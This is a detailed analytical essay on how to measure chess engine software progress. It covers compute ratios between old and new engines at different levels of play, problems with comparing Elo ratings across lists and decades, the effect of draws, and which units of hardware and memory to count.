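The compute ratio between two engines generally depends on the level of play at which they are compared. If each engine's strength is plotted against computing power on a logarithmic scale, the horizontal distance between the two curves gives the ratio. That distance is the same at every level only if the new engine's curve is the old one's shifted sideways.

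### When the curves are not parallel

Let x be the number of times the hardware has doubled in speed, and suppose that two engines have these ratings:

old engine: 2400 + 50x

new engine: 2500 + 80x

The old engine reaches 2400 at x = 0 and the new one at x = −1.25, on a computer 2.4 times slower. At a level of 3000, the old engine needs 12 doublings and the new one 6.25. The difference is 5.75 doublings, so the ratio is now about 54. In general,

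log₂ G(L) = 0.0075 · L − 16.75

so the ratio doubles whenever the reference level rises by 133 points. Below 2233 it is less than 1, and the old engine is the more efficient of the two. If the new engine also gained only 50 points per doubling, its lead of 100 points would always be worth two doublings, and the ratio would be 4 at every level.

The same distinction appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where a straight line relates the capability of AI models to the logarithm of the computation used to train them. Algorithms that raise the whole line save the same proportion of computation at every level of capability, while those that make it steeper save more at some levels than at others.

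Real engines' curves can meet or cross, so even which engine is more efficient can depend on the level chosen. Osterlund played Stockfish, Crafty and his own engine Texel against each other with 6, 12 and 24 seconds for 60 moves, in a tournament of 14,976 games. Crafty was 72 points ahead of Texel at 6 seconds, but the two were level at 24, with a margin of error of about 16 points each time. Texel therefore needed about 8 seconds to match Crafty's 6-second strength, a ratio of 1.3, and about 24 seconds to match its 24-second strength, a ratio of 1. In *Stockfish scaling*, Laskos reported that Stockfish was weaker than Houdini 3 and Komodo 6 in extremely fast games but at least their equal in long ones.

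Because the curves flatten, the ratio can rise with the level even if the new engine's rating lead is the same at every amount of computing power. On Houdini 3's curve, gaining 100 rating points took 1.3 times as many nodes at around 4,000 nodes per move and 2.4 times as many at around 4 million.

The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 showed a similar pattern. At equal time, version 14 was 164 points behind in the 60-second games and about 160 behind in the 10-second games, judging by how much it gained from extra time. Yet to match version 17, it needed about sixteen times the computing power in the slower games and only about six times in the fast ones. This is the best evidence that the level matters, because the engines and openings were the same and the matches were very long.

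Erdil and colleagues used a single constant to convert rating gains into computing power, so their estimate does not vary with the level of play. They found that Stockfish's software efficiency grew by 55% a year, which means the computing power needed for a given strength halved every 1.6 years. Elsewhere in their paper, they acknowledge that software progress depends on scale and is difficult to reduce to one multiplier.

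The old engine's strength may level off as computing power increases, in which case no ratio exists for levels of play above that ceiling. Nobody has demonstrated such a ceiling for a 1990s engine, but some anecdotes suggest one. In the discussion with Osterlund, one programmer described the engine Jonny at the 2011 world championship, running on more than 800 cores and searching 40 plies deep. At 70 points per doubling, the extra cores should have added about 630 points. He thought it played far below that level, and it lost a game after castling into trouble, an error of judgement that the deep search did not correct. One game is weak evidence, and 800 cores duplicate much of each other's work, which could also explain the shortfall.

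A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gave a clearer example from Go. KataGo, an engine built around a large neural network, reached a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search. According to the commenter, older Go engines could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters.

### Better software, bigger computers and adaptation

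Christiano proposed his two tests to divide progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public information was enough to separate the first two, but that the third was hard to evaluate.

Adaptation includes making better use of many cores, as well as methods that need deep searches or a large memory. Another commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that Stockfish's lead over other modern engines grows when many cores are available, because its developers have worked on how the cores share their table of positions. An engine on a single-core 1995 PC would not benefit from that work.

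The ratio includes little adaptation when measured at the old engine's level and all of it when measured at the new engine's level. In his 2021 comment about the 1995 championship, for example, Christiano compared the factor of 50 from software at 1995 strength with a hardware improvement of far more than 1,000, so hardware seemed several times as important. He thought software would look much more important at 2015 strength, because old programs basically cannot reach that strength on any amount of hardware.

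Some programmers think that nearly all the software progress is adaptation. In the 2025 discussion with syzygy, Christopher Whittington argued that NNUE and some of Stockfish's best search methods need a lot of memory. He added that Stockfish gathers a lot of information about a position in the first milliseconds of its search, which requires a fast processor. He guessed that some progress didn't depend on speed or memory, "but not that much". Another programmer replied that he could barely fit NNUE into 320 kilobytes. That is too much for the home computers of the 1980s, but a 1995 PC had several megabytes.

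Matthew Hull raised a similar doubt in the 2010–11 discussion with Don. He suspected that on a slow enough computer, perhaps a 90 MHz Pentium, advanced methods would take too much time at each node to be worth using. Laskos tested this by playing Houdini 1.5a against Deep Shredder 9 at a twentieth of a second per move, with one megabyte of memory for stored positions. He considered these conditions roughly equivalent to a normal game on a computer 12 to 14 years old. Houdini scored 3,067.5 out of 3,200, a lead of 546 ± 25 Elo points. Hull objected that nobody had optimised Shredder for modern processors, but Laskos estimated that doubling its speed would add only about 70 Elo points.

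The factor of 50 also shows that progress was not all adaptation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in AI where better algorithms help only developers who have enough training computation to use them. The equivalent in chess would be a modern engine that played no better than Fritz when both ran on a 1995 PC, but Stockfish 8 played much better.

Measuring at a low level of play may still understate progress, because most programmers stopped writing engines for slow computers. In the discussion with syzygy, one participant asked how much today's programmers could improve on the Mephisto Nigel Short, a dedicated chess computer with a 5 MHz processor and an SSDF rating of 1950. Uri Blass guessed at least 200 points, but said that nobody would do the work without being paid. At 70 points per doubling, 200 points are equal to a factor of about 7 in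 computing power, which is a small gain for more than 30 years.

Some programmers still write tiny engines. Roman Zhukov mentioned Minifish, an NNUE engine that compresses to less than 64 kilobytes. But Minifish and the four-kilobyte engines limit program size, not processor speed, so they only partly replace the abandoned task.

Progress at low levels may have slowed. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 needed about 32,000 nodes per move to reach a rating of 2689, which is Hippke's estimate for Rebel 6 on a modern processor. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 13 equalled Rebel with 20,000. The number of nodes fell by a factor of only 1.6 in about four years, and each node took longer to evaluate because of NNUE. At the 55% a year that Erdil and colleagues found, the reduction would have been a factor of between six and seven. However,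 the result depends on Rebel's rating. If Rebel was 300 points stronger than Hippke's estimate, which is possible, the factor would be about 8 and there would be no sign of a slowdown.

Part of the difference between the high-level and low-level results may come from diminishing returns to search, as in the matches between Stockfish 14 and 17. The difference therefore may not all reflect adaptation, meaning programmers designing for bigger computers.

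### Do the published ratios show faster progress?

Kovaci ran the newest long-range match in 2026, reported in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*. He gave Houdini 6.03, from 2017, 100 times as much time as Stockfish 18. Stockfish had 9 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and still won by 65.5 to 34.5. That score implies a lead of 111 Elo points, with a 95% range of about 65 to 160, so Houdini would need more than 100 times as much compute as Stockfish to match it.

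The choice of later engine also matters. Kovaci played Houdini against twenty recent engines at the same odds, and after 36 rounds Houdini had scored 358.5 points from 720 games. A factor of 100 therefore made Houdini almost exactly equal to the field as a whole, but Houdini scored only 12.5 out of 36 against Stockfish 17.

The table sets the match with Stockfish 18 beside the earlier ratios and gives the level at which each applies.

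| Old engine | Later engine | Reference level | Compute ratio | Years apart | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fritz (1995) | Stockfish 8 (2016) | Fritz on a 1995 PC | 50 | 21 | 3.7 |
| Rebel 6 (1994) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | Rebel on a modern laptop | 800 | 27 | 2.8 |
| Shredder 9 (2005) | Stockfish 8 (2016) | Kasparov's rating, about 2850 | about 660 (estimate) | 11 | 1.2 |
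| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish, April 2020 | Fruit with 157 seconds per move | about 2,400 (estimate) | 15 | 1.3 |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | Stockfish 13 in games of 30 seconds or less | 32 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Houdini 6.03 (2017) | Stockfish 18 (2026) | Stockfish 18 in 9-second games | more than 100 | 8 | less than 1.2 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | Stockfish 17 in 10-second games | about 6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
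| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | Stockfish 17 in 60-second games | about 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The doubling time falls from 3.7 years in the first row to 0.8 in the last. Progress may have accelerated, but the reference level also generally rises down the table, and a higher level can shorten the doubling time on its own. If the code of the two invented engines stays the same and the reference level rises by 50 points a year, the long-run rate at the top of SSDF's list, their compute ratio doubles every 2.7 years.

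Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found both effects in language models. They compared the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They then considered a series of models that use the same improved Transformer but are trained with steadily more computation. The series shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but a constant twofold advantage, and therefore no progress, when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

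The periods in the table also overlap, since the 27 years between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 include the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Subtracting the doublings in the shorter period from those in the longer one is valid only if both ratios apply at the same level of play. Stockfish 13 searched 20,000 nodes per move when it equalled Rebel and 375,000 in one of the tests where it equalled Stockfish 3. If the subtraction is valid, Rebel's factor of 800, or 9.6 doublings, minus the five doublings since Stockfish 3 leaves 4.6 for the first 19 years, or one every 4.1 years. Progress would then have become more than twice as fast after 2013.

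The rows also don't form a steady trend. The two comparisons that start in 2005 have shorter doubling times than the one between Stockfish 3 and 13, which starts eight years later. Progress may still have accelerated, for instance when Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020. To find out, someone would have to run engines from several dates on the same computer and measure how much time each needs to reach one fixed level.

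### Choosing a level

World-champion strength is the right level for asking when an ordinary computer could first have beaten the best human, if later software had existed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the highest human rating as 2882, which is probably higher than it would have been if players could not learn from engines. This barely affects the ratio, because Stockfish 8 needs only about 13% more nodes to go from 2850 to 2882. A bigger problem is that no PC engine of the 1990s played at this level, so the comparison has to start from a later engine or extrapolate.

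Thinking time also causes confusion at this level. Zhukov quoted an experiment in which Stockfish 17.1 became superhuman at around 100 nodes per second, but did not give the time per move. Version 17.1 searches about 35% as many nodes per second as version 6 on the same computer. If version 8 is about as fast as version 6, the computing power needed has fallen since 2016 by a factor of 1.6 if the experiment allowed three minutes per move, but by a factor of about 13 if it allowed 22.5 seconds.

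The old champion's level is instead suited to estimating what today's software would have been worth to programmers at the time. Christiano imagined a chess project that travelled back in time with 20 years of progress. Using this level avoids guessing how an old engine would behave on a huge computer, but it requires a later engine that plays well on a small one.

If the target is today's top level, the measure is how much computing power an old engine would need to play that well. This should include gains from adaptation, since the aim is to count everything that later programmers contributed. The number is likely to be enormous. It depends on extrapolating the old engine's curve of strength against computing power, and it will change whenever the best engine improves.

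With a moving level, one compares each engine with its predecessor at the strength of its own time and multiplies the ratios. The result shows how quickly programmers improved on the best play of their day. The table gives a factor of 32 from Stockfish 3 to 13 and 16 from Stockfish 14 to 17. Leaving out the step from 13 to 14, the product is 512 in about 11 years, or one doubling every 1.2 years. This method also avoids the false growth in the language-model example, because two successive models with the same algorithm have a ratio of 1.

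But the product of such a chain is not the time that Stockfish 3 would need to match Stockfish 17, because a chain gives the same answer as a direct comparison only if every link uses the same level. Suppose that a third invented engine, rated 2450 + 65x, came between the other two. The old engine needs 3.2 times as much computing power as the third to reach 2600, and the third needs 4.6 times as much as the new engine to reach 3000. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 15, while the direct ratio between the old and new engines is 6.7 at 2600 and 54 at 3000.

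Measuring progress at a range of levels shows where it happened, and is the best choice for anyone without a narrower question in mind. Christiano's ideal experiment would also cover a range. This takes only modest extra work if both engines can reach the levels in reasonable time, because one set of games for each engine then gives the ratio at every level.

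## Can an Elo rating mark the same strength across thirty years?

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* measures the gap between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 by subtracting Rebel's SSDF rating from the 1990s (2415) from Stockfish's CCRL rating from 2021 (3544). The subtraction makes sense only if both lists use the same scale, and nothing in the Elo system ensures that they do.

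An Elo rating describes a player's strength only in relation to others in the same pool. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so a list's organisers could add 500 points to every rating without changing any predicted result. Two pools can share a scale if enough players compete in both. SSDF and CCRL test many of the same programs, but on different computers and at different time controls, so a program on both lists is not quite the same player on each.

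### Anchors, new computers and drift

Somebody has to choose the overall level of each rating list, and the choice is arbitrary. For example, Ed Schröder, Rebel's author, posted a list in reply to Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, that has Fruit 2.1 at exactly 2700 and two entries labelled "Anchor Engine" at 3150 and 3400. The level of the other ratings depends on such choices.

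SSDF keeps its tournament time control but replaces its test computers every few years. A program has a separate entry for each computer it runs on, and games between old and new entries link the ratings. Hippke lists six of these machines, from a 90 MHz Pentium to the i7-4770K. He attributes all six to CCRL, but CCRL started only in 2005, so the first four, up to a 1,200 MHz Athlon, were almost certainly SSDF's.

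CCRL instead reduces the thinking time as computers get faster. It originally allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves on a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64, and Banks gives the current allowance as 15 minutes on the i7-4770K. A rise at the top of CCRL's list therefore comes mostly from software, while one at the top of SSDF's can come from either software or hardware.

In 2008, SSDF moved some programs from the Athlon to a quad-core Intel Q6600, and Grace reports that the average rating rose by 120 points. If SSDF had moved every program at once and started a new pool, the average need not have changed, because all the programs would have gained together. The rise could appear only because the list still contained results from the old computer.

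AI Impacts treats the ratings of SSDF's yearly leaders from 1984 to 2018 as one series and finds a jump in 2008 equal to four years of normal progress. New hardware accounts for 120 points of that jump, or 2.4 years of progress at 50 points a year.

Ratings also move when neither the programs nor the computers change. Between 2007 and 2012, apart from the 2008 jump, the top rating on SSDF's list fell about as often as it rose. Grace points out that the best available play should not have got worse, since the older programs still existed. On the list of CEGT, another testing group, all the top engines lost around 200 points at the same time in 2012, probably because the group changed its method. Taken at face value, at 70 points per doubling of computing power, that drop would mean that chess software suddenly needed seven times as much computing power to play at the same strength. Banks told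 Grace that some late jumps on CCRL's list also most likely came from experiments with the rating method.

CCRL's website can show how much each engine's rating has changed since an earlier list, as a participant explained in *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025). Users can also shift one list before comparing them, to line up the ratings of engines that appear on both. This removes any change in the overall rating level, but it doesn't correct for gaps between engines that have stretched or shrunk.

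The choice of opponents can have a similar effect. In *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)* (2012), one participant argued that an engine would lose rating points if it stopped playing much weaker opponents. If the Elo formula fitted engine games perfectly, the strength of its opponents would not affect an engine's rating on average.

Even two current rating lists give different figures for long-run progress. Banks, in *Progress over the last 18 years*, put Stockfish 17 ahead of Spike 1.1, an engine from 2006, by 950 points on CCRL's single-processor list. Another tester replied that the gap on CEGT's list was already over 1,100. At 70 points per doubling of computing power, the difference of at least 150 points between the lists corresponds to more than a fourfold difference in computing power.

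### Kasparov's 2850

Kasparov's rating comes from a third pool, the human players of the World Chess Federation. Hippke compared it with Stockfish 8's rating on CCRL's scale and with older programs' ratings from SSDF. A contributor to the forum discussion *this is the same stockfish we have here?* objected to this kind of comparison because "there is no formula to transform CCRL rating points to human elo". The contributor added that one could convert ratings using old versions of Fritz that played against humans, but the result would not be accurate.

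The link is weak because there were so few games. According to Regan, the notable matches between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions over 40 years total a few hundred games at most, with no more than a dozen for any major version of a program. Three matches in his table, from 2002 and 2003, would be natural links. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with Fritz X3D. The programs scored 9 out of 18, which suggests that they were as strong as the two best-known players of the time. But even if one treats the three programs as a single player, the margin of error is about 120 points either way, assuming half the games were draws. The computers in these matches may also have been faster than the SSDF's.

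An error of that size would make Hippke's dates less exact without overturning his conclusion. On his curve, Stockfish 8 needs 83,000 nodes per move for a rating of 2850. If Kasparov's strength corresponded to 2650 on CCRL's scale, Stockfish would need 29,000 nodes to match him, and if it corresponded to 3050, Stockfish would need 336,000. The PC speeds that Hippke collected doubled about every 11 months between 1995 and 1999, so the first year a PC could have matched Kasparov would move about a year and a half earlier or two years later.

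The compute ratio of about 660 between Shredder 9 and Stockfish 8 is valid only if the two engines are equally strong, whether or not 2850 was really Kasparov's strength. Shredder's rating comes from SSDF and Stockfish's from CCRL, so an offset between those lists would change the ratio. "The strength of Shredder 9 on a 1,200 MHz Athlon" would be a better name for this level than "Kasparov's level", because a match between the two engines could test whether Stockfish 8 reaches it.

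### Stockfish against itself

Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the developers' own matches between versions, but only 379 points stronger on CCRL's list, where each version plays many other engines. Hippke concluded that testing versions against each other inflates the difference.

A likely reason is that two versions of Stockfish share most of their code. The newer version finds nearly everything the older one does, plus a little more, so a small improvement decides many of the games. Against an unrelated engine, differences in style and knowledge also decide games, so the improvement decides fewer of them.

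Using Erdil and colleagues' constant of 142.987, a rating gap of 631 points corresponds to an 83-fold reduction in computing power, and a gap of 379 points corresponds to a 14-fold reduction. Hippke directly measured a 32-fold reduction, which corresponds to 496 points under the same constant, almost halfway between the two rating gaps.

The constant should suit the 631 points better because it comes from self-play, but it describes very small speed-ups. In the eightfold self-play match, each doubling was worth only 73 points. At that rate, 631 points imply a 400-fold reduction in computing power, and 379 points imply a 37-fold reduction. Someone who had only the ratings could defend any figure from 14 to 400. The 32-fold measurement has weaknesses, especially the short games, but it doesn't depend on a rating gap or a value for each doubling.

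### Draws at the top

Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processor cores, led the blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed on 16 May from nearly two million games. The table shows how the share of draws changes further down the list.

| Rank | Engine | Rating | Draws |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 75% |
| 2 | Torch v4 | 3785 | 80% |
| 3 | Obsidian 16.0 | 3778 | 80% |
| 10 | Caissa 1.22 | 3752 | 84% |
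| 100 | Cheng 4.48 | 3453 | 61% |
| 200 | Wahoo 4.0.0 | 3084 | 39% |
| 299–300 | Coiled 1.2 | 2729 | 24% |

The top ten engines are within 40 points of each other, and Reckless 0.9.0, which shares fifth place, drew 90% of its games. In September 2026, Reckless led Stockfish 18 by 4101 to 4093 on one of CCRL's lists for rearranged starting positions. CCRL was just starting to test Stockfish 19 that month.

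The ratings in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) are even closer together. Stockfish 15 is rated 3574 after 480 games, one point behind the leader, Leela Chess Zero, and level with Stockfish 13 from the year before. Computer Chess Index puts version 15 ahead of version 13 by 98 points at its short time control and 59 at its very long one. Sampling error could explain about 20 points of the discrepancy if 80% of SSDF's games were draws. SSDF also equips engines with opening books, so its ratings partly reflect the choice of book.

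Draws can shrink a rating gap considerably. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, posted in early 2026, reports 3,000 fast games in which Stockfish 18 had 916 wins, 1,942 draws and 142 losses against Stockfish 15. Its score of 63% corresponds to a lead of 92 Elo points. Excluding draws, it won 87% of the games, which corresponds to a lead of 324 points.

The way CCRL calculates ratings shrinks the gaps further. In a reply to Schröder's *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), Kaufman warned that BayesElo, the program CCRL uses, compresses ratings more as draws become more common. He thought it might halve the latest gains, and that people would wrongly conclude that progress was faltering. CEGT uses Ordo, which applies the normal Elo formula, and this may partly explain why its ratings span a wider range.

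BayesElo in effect counts each draw as one win plus one loss. Suppose that two engines are close in strength, that draws make up a share d of their games, and that the stronger engine's wins exceed its losses by a share m. The ordinary formula makes the gap proportional to m, while BayesElo makes it proportional to

m / (1 + d)

The same surplus of wins therefore produces a rating gap 25% smaller when 75% of games are draws than when 31% are. CCRL's blitz list fits this well. Stockfish 17.1 scored 62.2% against opponents rated 76 points lower on average, while the ordinary formula gives a gap of 87 points for that score. Much further down the list, Aconcagua 5.1.0 drew 31% of its games and scored 58% against opponents rated 64 points lower on average, while the ordinary formula gives 56. Relative to the ordinary formula, Stockfish's gap is 22% smaller than Aconcagua's. Kaufman's guess of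 one half is the limit of the expression above as the share of draws goes from none to all.

Regan uses draws to argue for a ceiling on ratings. If an engine can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, no opponent can score more than 1 − d/2 against it. The opponent's lead is then at most

400 · log₁₀((1 − d/2) / (d/2))

points. An engine that could always draw half its games would be within 191 points of perfection, and one that could draw 80% would be within 70. An improvement near such a ceiling could save an enormous amount of computing power and barely move the rating.

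Rating gaps widen again when games start from unbalanced positions. In the 60-second matches between Stockfish 14 and 17, such positions nearly doubled the value of extra time. Gaps between different engines are also wider on CCRL's list for double Fischer random chess, in which each side starts with its own random arrangement of pieces. Stockfish 17.1 leads Dragon 3.3 by 128 points on that list, compared with 29 on the blitz list. It leads PlentyChess 6.0.2 by 129 points instead of 17, and Caissa 1.22 by 87 instead of 40. The blitz ratings are for eight cores, so the starting positions may not explain the whole difference.

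Uri Blass suggested following each draw with another game until one side wins. Schröder applied this idea to his list of 117 engines by leaving out draws. On that list, Stockfish 13 won 1,157 of its 1,203 decisive games and is rated 4098, 449 points above Stockfish 11. With draws included, Computer Chess Index puts the gap between the two at 205 points at its short time control and 151 at its long one. Kaufman said that ratings without draws avoid the usual shrinking of gains in longer games. As a shortcut, he suggested playing from openings on the edge between a win and a draw, rating the games normally, and doubling the gain.

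Ratings that leave out draws are less precise, however, because they discard most of the games between strong engines. Stockfish 13's rating without draws has a margin of error of 51 points. Kaufman noted that too few decisive games would remain in matches lasting several hours on many cores. He proposed removing one of White's pawns and counting draws as wins for White. Blass objected that this is not exactly chess, and that programmers could tune their engines for the new rule.

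Leaving out draws widens the rating gaps, but it also increases the gain from extra computing power. Houdini 3's gain from its largest doubling rises from 78 to 247 points. The larger gaps therefore do not mean that software progress was faster than people thought. When a gap is converted to computing power, the gap and the value of a doubling have to come from the same kind of rating.

### Comparisons without a common scale

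A direct match at equal strength avoids most of these problems. The experimenter adjusts one engine's time until both score 50%, which happens when wins equal losses, regardless of the number of draws. The ordinary formula, BayesElo and ratings that exclude draws then all give a rating gap of zero, at least if both engines play White equally often. The match needs no anchor, and draws affect only its precision. It would show whether Shredder and Stockfish are equally strong at the node counts their ratings imply.

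But a match can reflect peculiarities of the two engines. Houdini 1.5a did much worse in direct games against Stockfish 10 than their ratings predicted, and a match between two versions of Stockfish may exaggerate the value of whatever changed between them. Testing both engines against a third would reduce this problem. H. G. Muller proposed using several versions of Leela Chess Zero as opponents, because he suspected that conventional ratings might mostly measure skill at short-range tactics. Kaufman had already run many such tests, with engines rated from about 2000 on CCRL's scale up to the latest Stockfish. The rating gaps were about a third smaller when measured against Leela, and he concluded that the progress was real but overstated.

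Even if the gap is a third smaller, the compute ratio may not be, since extra time may also add fewer points against Leela. To find the ratio, one would adjust the old engine's time until it scored as well against Leela as the new engine did. This takes about four times as many games as a direct match for the same precision, because each engine's score against Leela has its own error.

A reference engine could mark the same strength across thirty years, which an Elo rating cannot do reliably. An experimenter could choose a freely available program, fix the number of nodes it searches per move, and measure how much time engines from 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2026 need to score 50% against it. Anyone could repeat the test later with the same program, and changes in rating methods would not affect the result. The result would still depend on that program's style, so using two or three unrelated programs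 would be safer.

Regan's method rates moves instead of results, so it can connect engines to human players, which neither kind of match does. He used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse nearly all the legal moves in each position, and fitted a statistical model to thousands of games by humans rated from 1600 to 2700. The model relates the size and frequency of a player's errors to the player's rating, so it can rate an engine that has never played a human. The method leaves out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

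For the 1997 match, the method rates Deep Blue's play at 2850 ± 190 and Kasparov's at 2585 ± 260. The margins are wide because the match had only 205 moves by each side. With 1,615 moves from a later computer championship, the margin falls to 55 points. An experimenter could easily produce that many moves with Rebel 6 on a simulated Pentium, or with a slowed Stockfish, and check whether 2415 on SSDF's old list or 2850 on CCRL's represents the same strength as it would for a human. Regan's results suggest that early estimates of computer ratings were basically right.

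The method would be of little use for current engines. Regan warns that it probably loses resolution before 3100, and its ratings for the leading programs at three computer championships fall from 3065 in 2011 to 2995 in 2013 and 2970 in 2015. It also measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka 3's, and gives little credit for setting the opponent difficult problems. A slowed Stockfish might play more like Rybka than a 1995 engine does, even if the two scored equally in a match.

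## What should count as computing power?

The experiments with old and new engines have measured computing power in several units. Hippke limited nodes in some tests and thinking time in others, and in 2020 he converted his node limits to instructions per second. All these units give the same compute ratio for two copies of one engine on one machine, but they can give different ratios for engines of different designs. None of them includes the work the programmers' computers did before the game started.

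### Nodes, seconds, instructions and money

An engine that needs n nodes per move and searches v nodes per second needs n / v seconds per move. For an old and a new engine on the same machine,

ratio in seconds = ratio in nodes × (v_new / v_old)

so the two ratios agree only if both engines search at the same speed. Often they don't. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) puts Stockfish at about 100 million positions per second with hand-written rules and 50 million with NNUE, while Leela Chess Zero manages 40,000. If Leela and the older Stockfish played equally well at those speeds, a count of nodes would make Leela 2,500 times as efficient, although each of its nodes takes a pass through a large neural network. The Fruit match has a milder version of the same problem, since Fruit had 1,100 times as long as Stockfish but searched nearly 1,500 times as many nodes.

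Search depth is an even worse unit. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 10 needs 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49, but its figures give a factor of only 6.6 at depth 20. Neither number is a compute ratio, because newer versions prune more heavily, and two versions searching to the same nominal depth don't play equally well.

Seconds on one machine are the natural unit for a direct match, but the result then applies only to that machine. To convert it for another processor, one can time the same program doing the same search on both. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, part of a standard set of processor benchmarks, has each machine run Stockfish on one thread, with a fixed search depth and 1,600 MB for stored positions, so only the time differs. That gives a good conversion for Stockfish, but Rebel or Shredder could gain more or less from the same change of processor.

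Instructions per second is an inconsistent measure of computing power for chess, because the same number of instructions does different amounts of search on different processors. Hippke's conversion through MIPS overstated the computing power of old processors, which searched less than half as many nodes per instruction as newer ones. Instructions also do more now, because a single one can perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

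Price provides a common scale for comparing different kinds of hardware. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares an Intel i7-4770K for 2013 with an AMD 5950X for 2021, each of which cost less than 1,000 dollars. The AMD was about eight times as fast, but it has 16 cores and the Intel has four, so each core was only about twice as fast. An engine that can use just one core, like most engines of the 1990s, would therefore have run only about twice as fast on the newer processor if it played one game at a time. A tester who plays 16 games at once gets the full eightfold gain, even with an old engine.

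### Hardware that suits some programs better

Running an engine on eight threads strengthens it less than giving it eight times the thinking time. In 1,000 games reported in *Useful data*, Stockfish with eight threads beat a single-threaded copy by 179 ± 14 Elo points. A copy with one thread and eight times the thinking time had won by 218. The developers divide these numbers to get an efficiency of "roughly 82%", but this overstates the efficiency because Elo points grow with the logarithm of computing power. At 73 points per doubling, 179 points correspond to about 2.5 doublings, or a factor of 5.5. Allowing for the margins of error, the eight threads were equivalent to between 4.6 and 6.6 times the thinking time on one thread. Hyatt's rule, which counts each core after the first as 0.7 of a core, gives 5.9.

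Longer searches use extra threads more efficiently. In other tests, the developers gave the single-threaded engine a fixed number of nodes and adjusted the multi-threaded engine's number until the two were equally strong. With 64 threads and the largest node budget they tried, the multi-threaded engine needed about twice as many nodes, an efficiency of around 50%. They extrapolate that efficiency would reach 80% or more with over 300 threads at championship time controls, if the machine's node rate keeps growing with the number of threads.

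Some software improvements help only on particular machines. Stockfish 17 (2024) improved how the engine places its data on computers with several processors. Stockfish's developers measured speed-ups of up to 2.8 times, but said typical consumer hardware would not benefit. The compute ratio between versions 16 and 17 could therefore be almost three times as large on a big server as on a home PC. In the 2020 forum thread *Elo gain by core doubling*, yurikvelo and Feh discussed a test in which Stockfish 11 gained much more from extra cores than Komodo 14. Feh pointed out that a difference in default settings might have skewed the result, since Stockfish 11 avoided draws against opponents it assumed to be weaker and Komodo did not.

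NNUE depends on vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The first networks mostly used 16-bit numbers, so a 256-bit instruction could add 16 of them at a time and a 512-bit instruction 32. A 90 MHz Pentium had no such instructions and would have had to add them one by one. The free chess website Lichess ran into a similar problem when it installed Stockfish 12 in users' web browsers in 2020. Experimental support for vector instructions helped, but the network still ran too slowly, so Lichess shipped the engine with the network switched off. Lichess still found considerable improvements over the previous version.

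Stockfish's developers announced in September 2026 that version 19 detects which instructions a processor has and runs the code written for them. The same version therefore runs somewhat different code on different processors.

Graphics processors carry out thousands of simple operations in parallel, which suits the large layers of Leela's network. They are of little use to an alpha-beta search, where the result for one move determines which replies the engine can skip. In the long forum thread with syzygy, Thorsten Czub asked in November 2025 whether using graphics processors should count as a jump in software or in hardware. He thought Stockfish used them during play, but Uri Blass pointed out that it runs only on ordinary processors. Stockfish's developers do use graphics processors to train its network.

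### How much memory matters

Hippke wrote that the size of an engine's hash table, which stores positions, has very little effect on its strength, apparently only a few Elo points for Stockfish. Christiano was less sure, and a commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* thought large hash tables accounted for much of engines' adaptation to new computers.

The Stockfish developers have since measured the effect for version 15.1. The first column of the table shows how many points the engine lost compared with using a 64 MB hash table, and the second shows the loss compared with using 256 MB. Margins of error are up to 13 points in the first column and 8 in the second.

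| Hash table | Loss with 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | Loss with 240 seconds plus 2.4 per move |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 MB | 0 | 1 |
| 16 MB | −1 | 21 |
| 8 MB | 11 | 32 |
| 4 MB | 22 | 52 |
| 1 MB | 48 | 95 |

Hippke was right about the scaled-down test. On a 90 MHz Pentium with three minutes per move, Stockfish 8 would search about 1.5 million nodes, close to what a modern core searches per move in the 60-second games. If the PC had 4 to 8 MB free for the table, the loss would be 11 to 22 points. At 73 points per doubling, Stockfish would need 10 to 25% more computing power to make up for that loss, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the factor of 50.

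The scaled-up test is more sensitive, because a longer search fills the table. For games on one thread, Stockfish's FAQ recommends 16 MB for 10-second games, 64 MB for 60-second games and 192 MB for three-minute games. It recommends eight times as much for eight threads. This supports Christiano's guess that memory should grow roughly in proportion to speed. But Rebel 6 accepts at most 512 MB. If it needs 10,000 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, it would spend most of that search with a full table. Part of the resulting ratio would then come from a limit in Rebel's configuration file, which its author could presumably have raised with little work.

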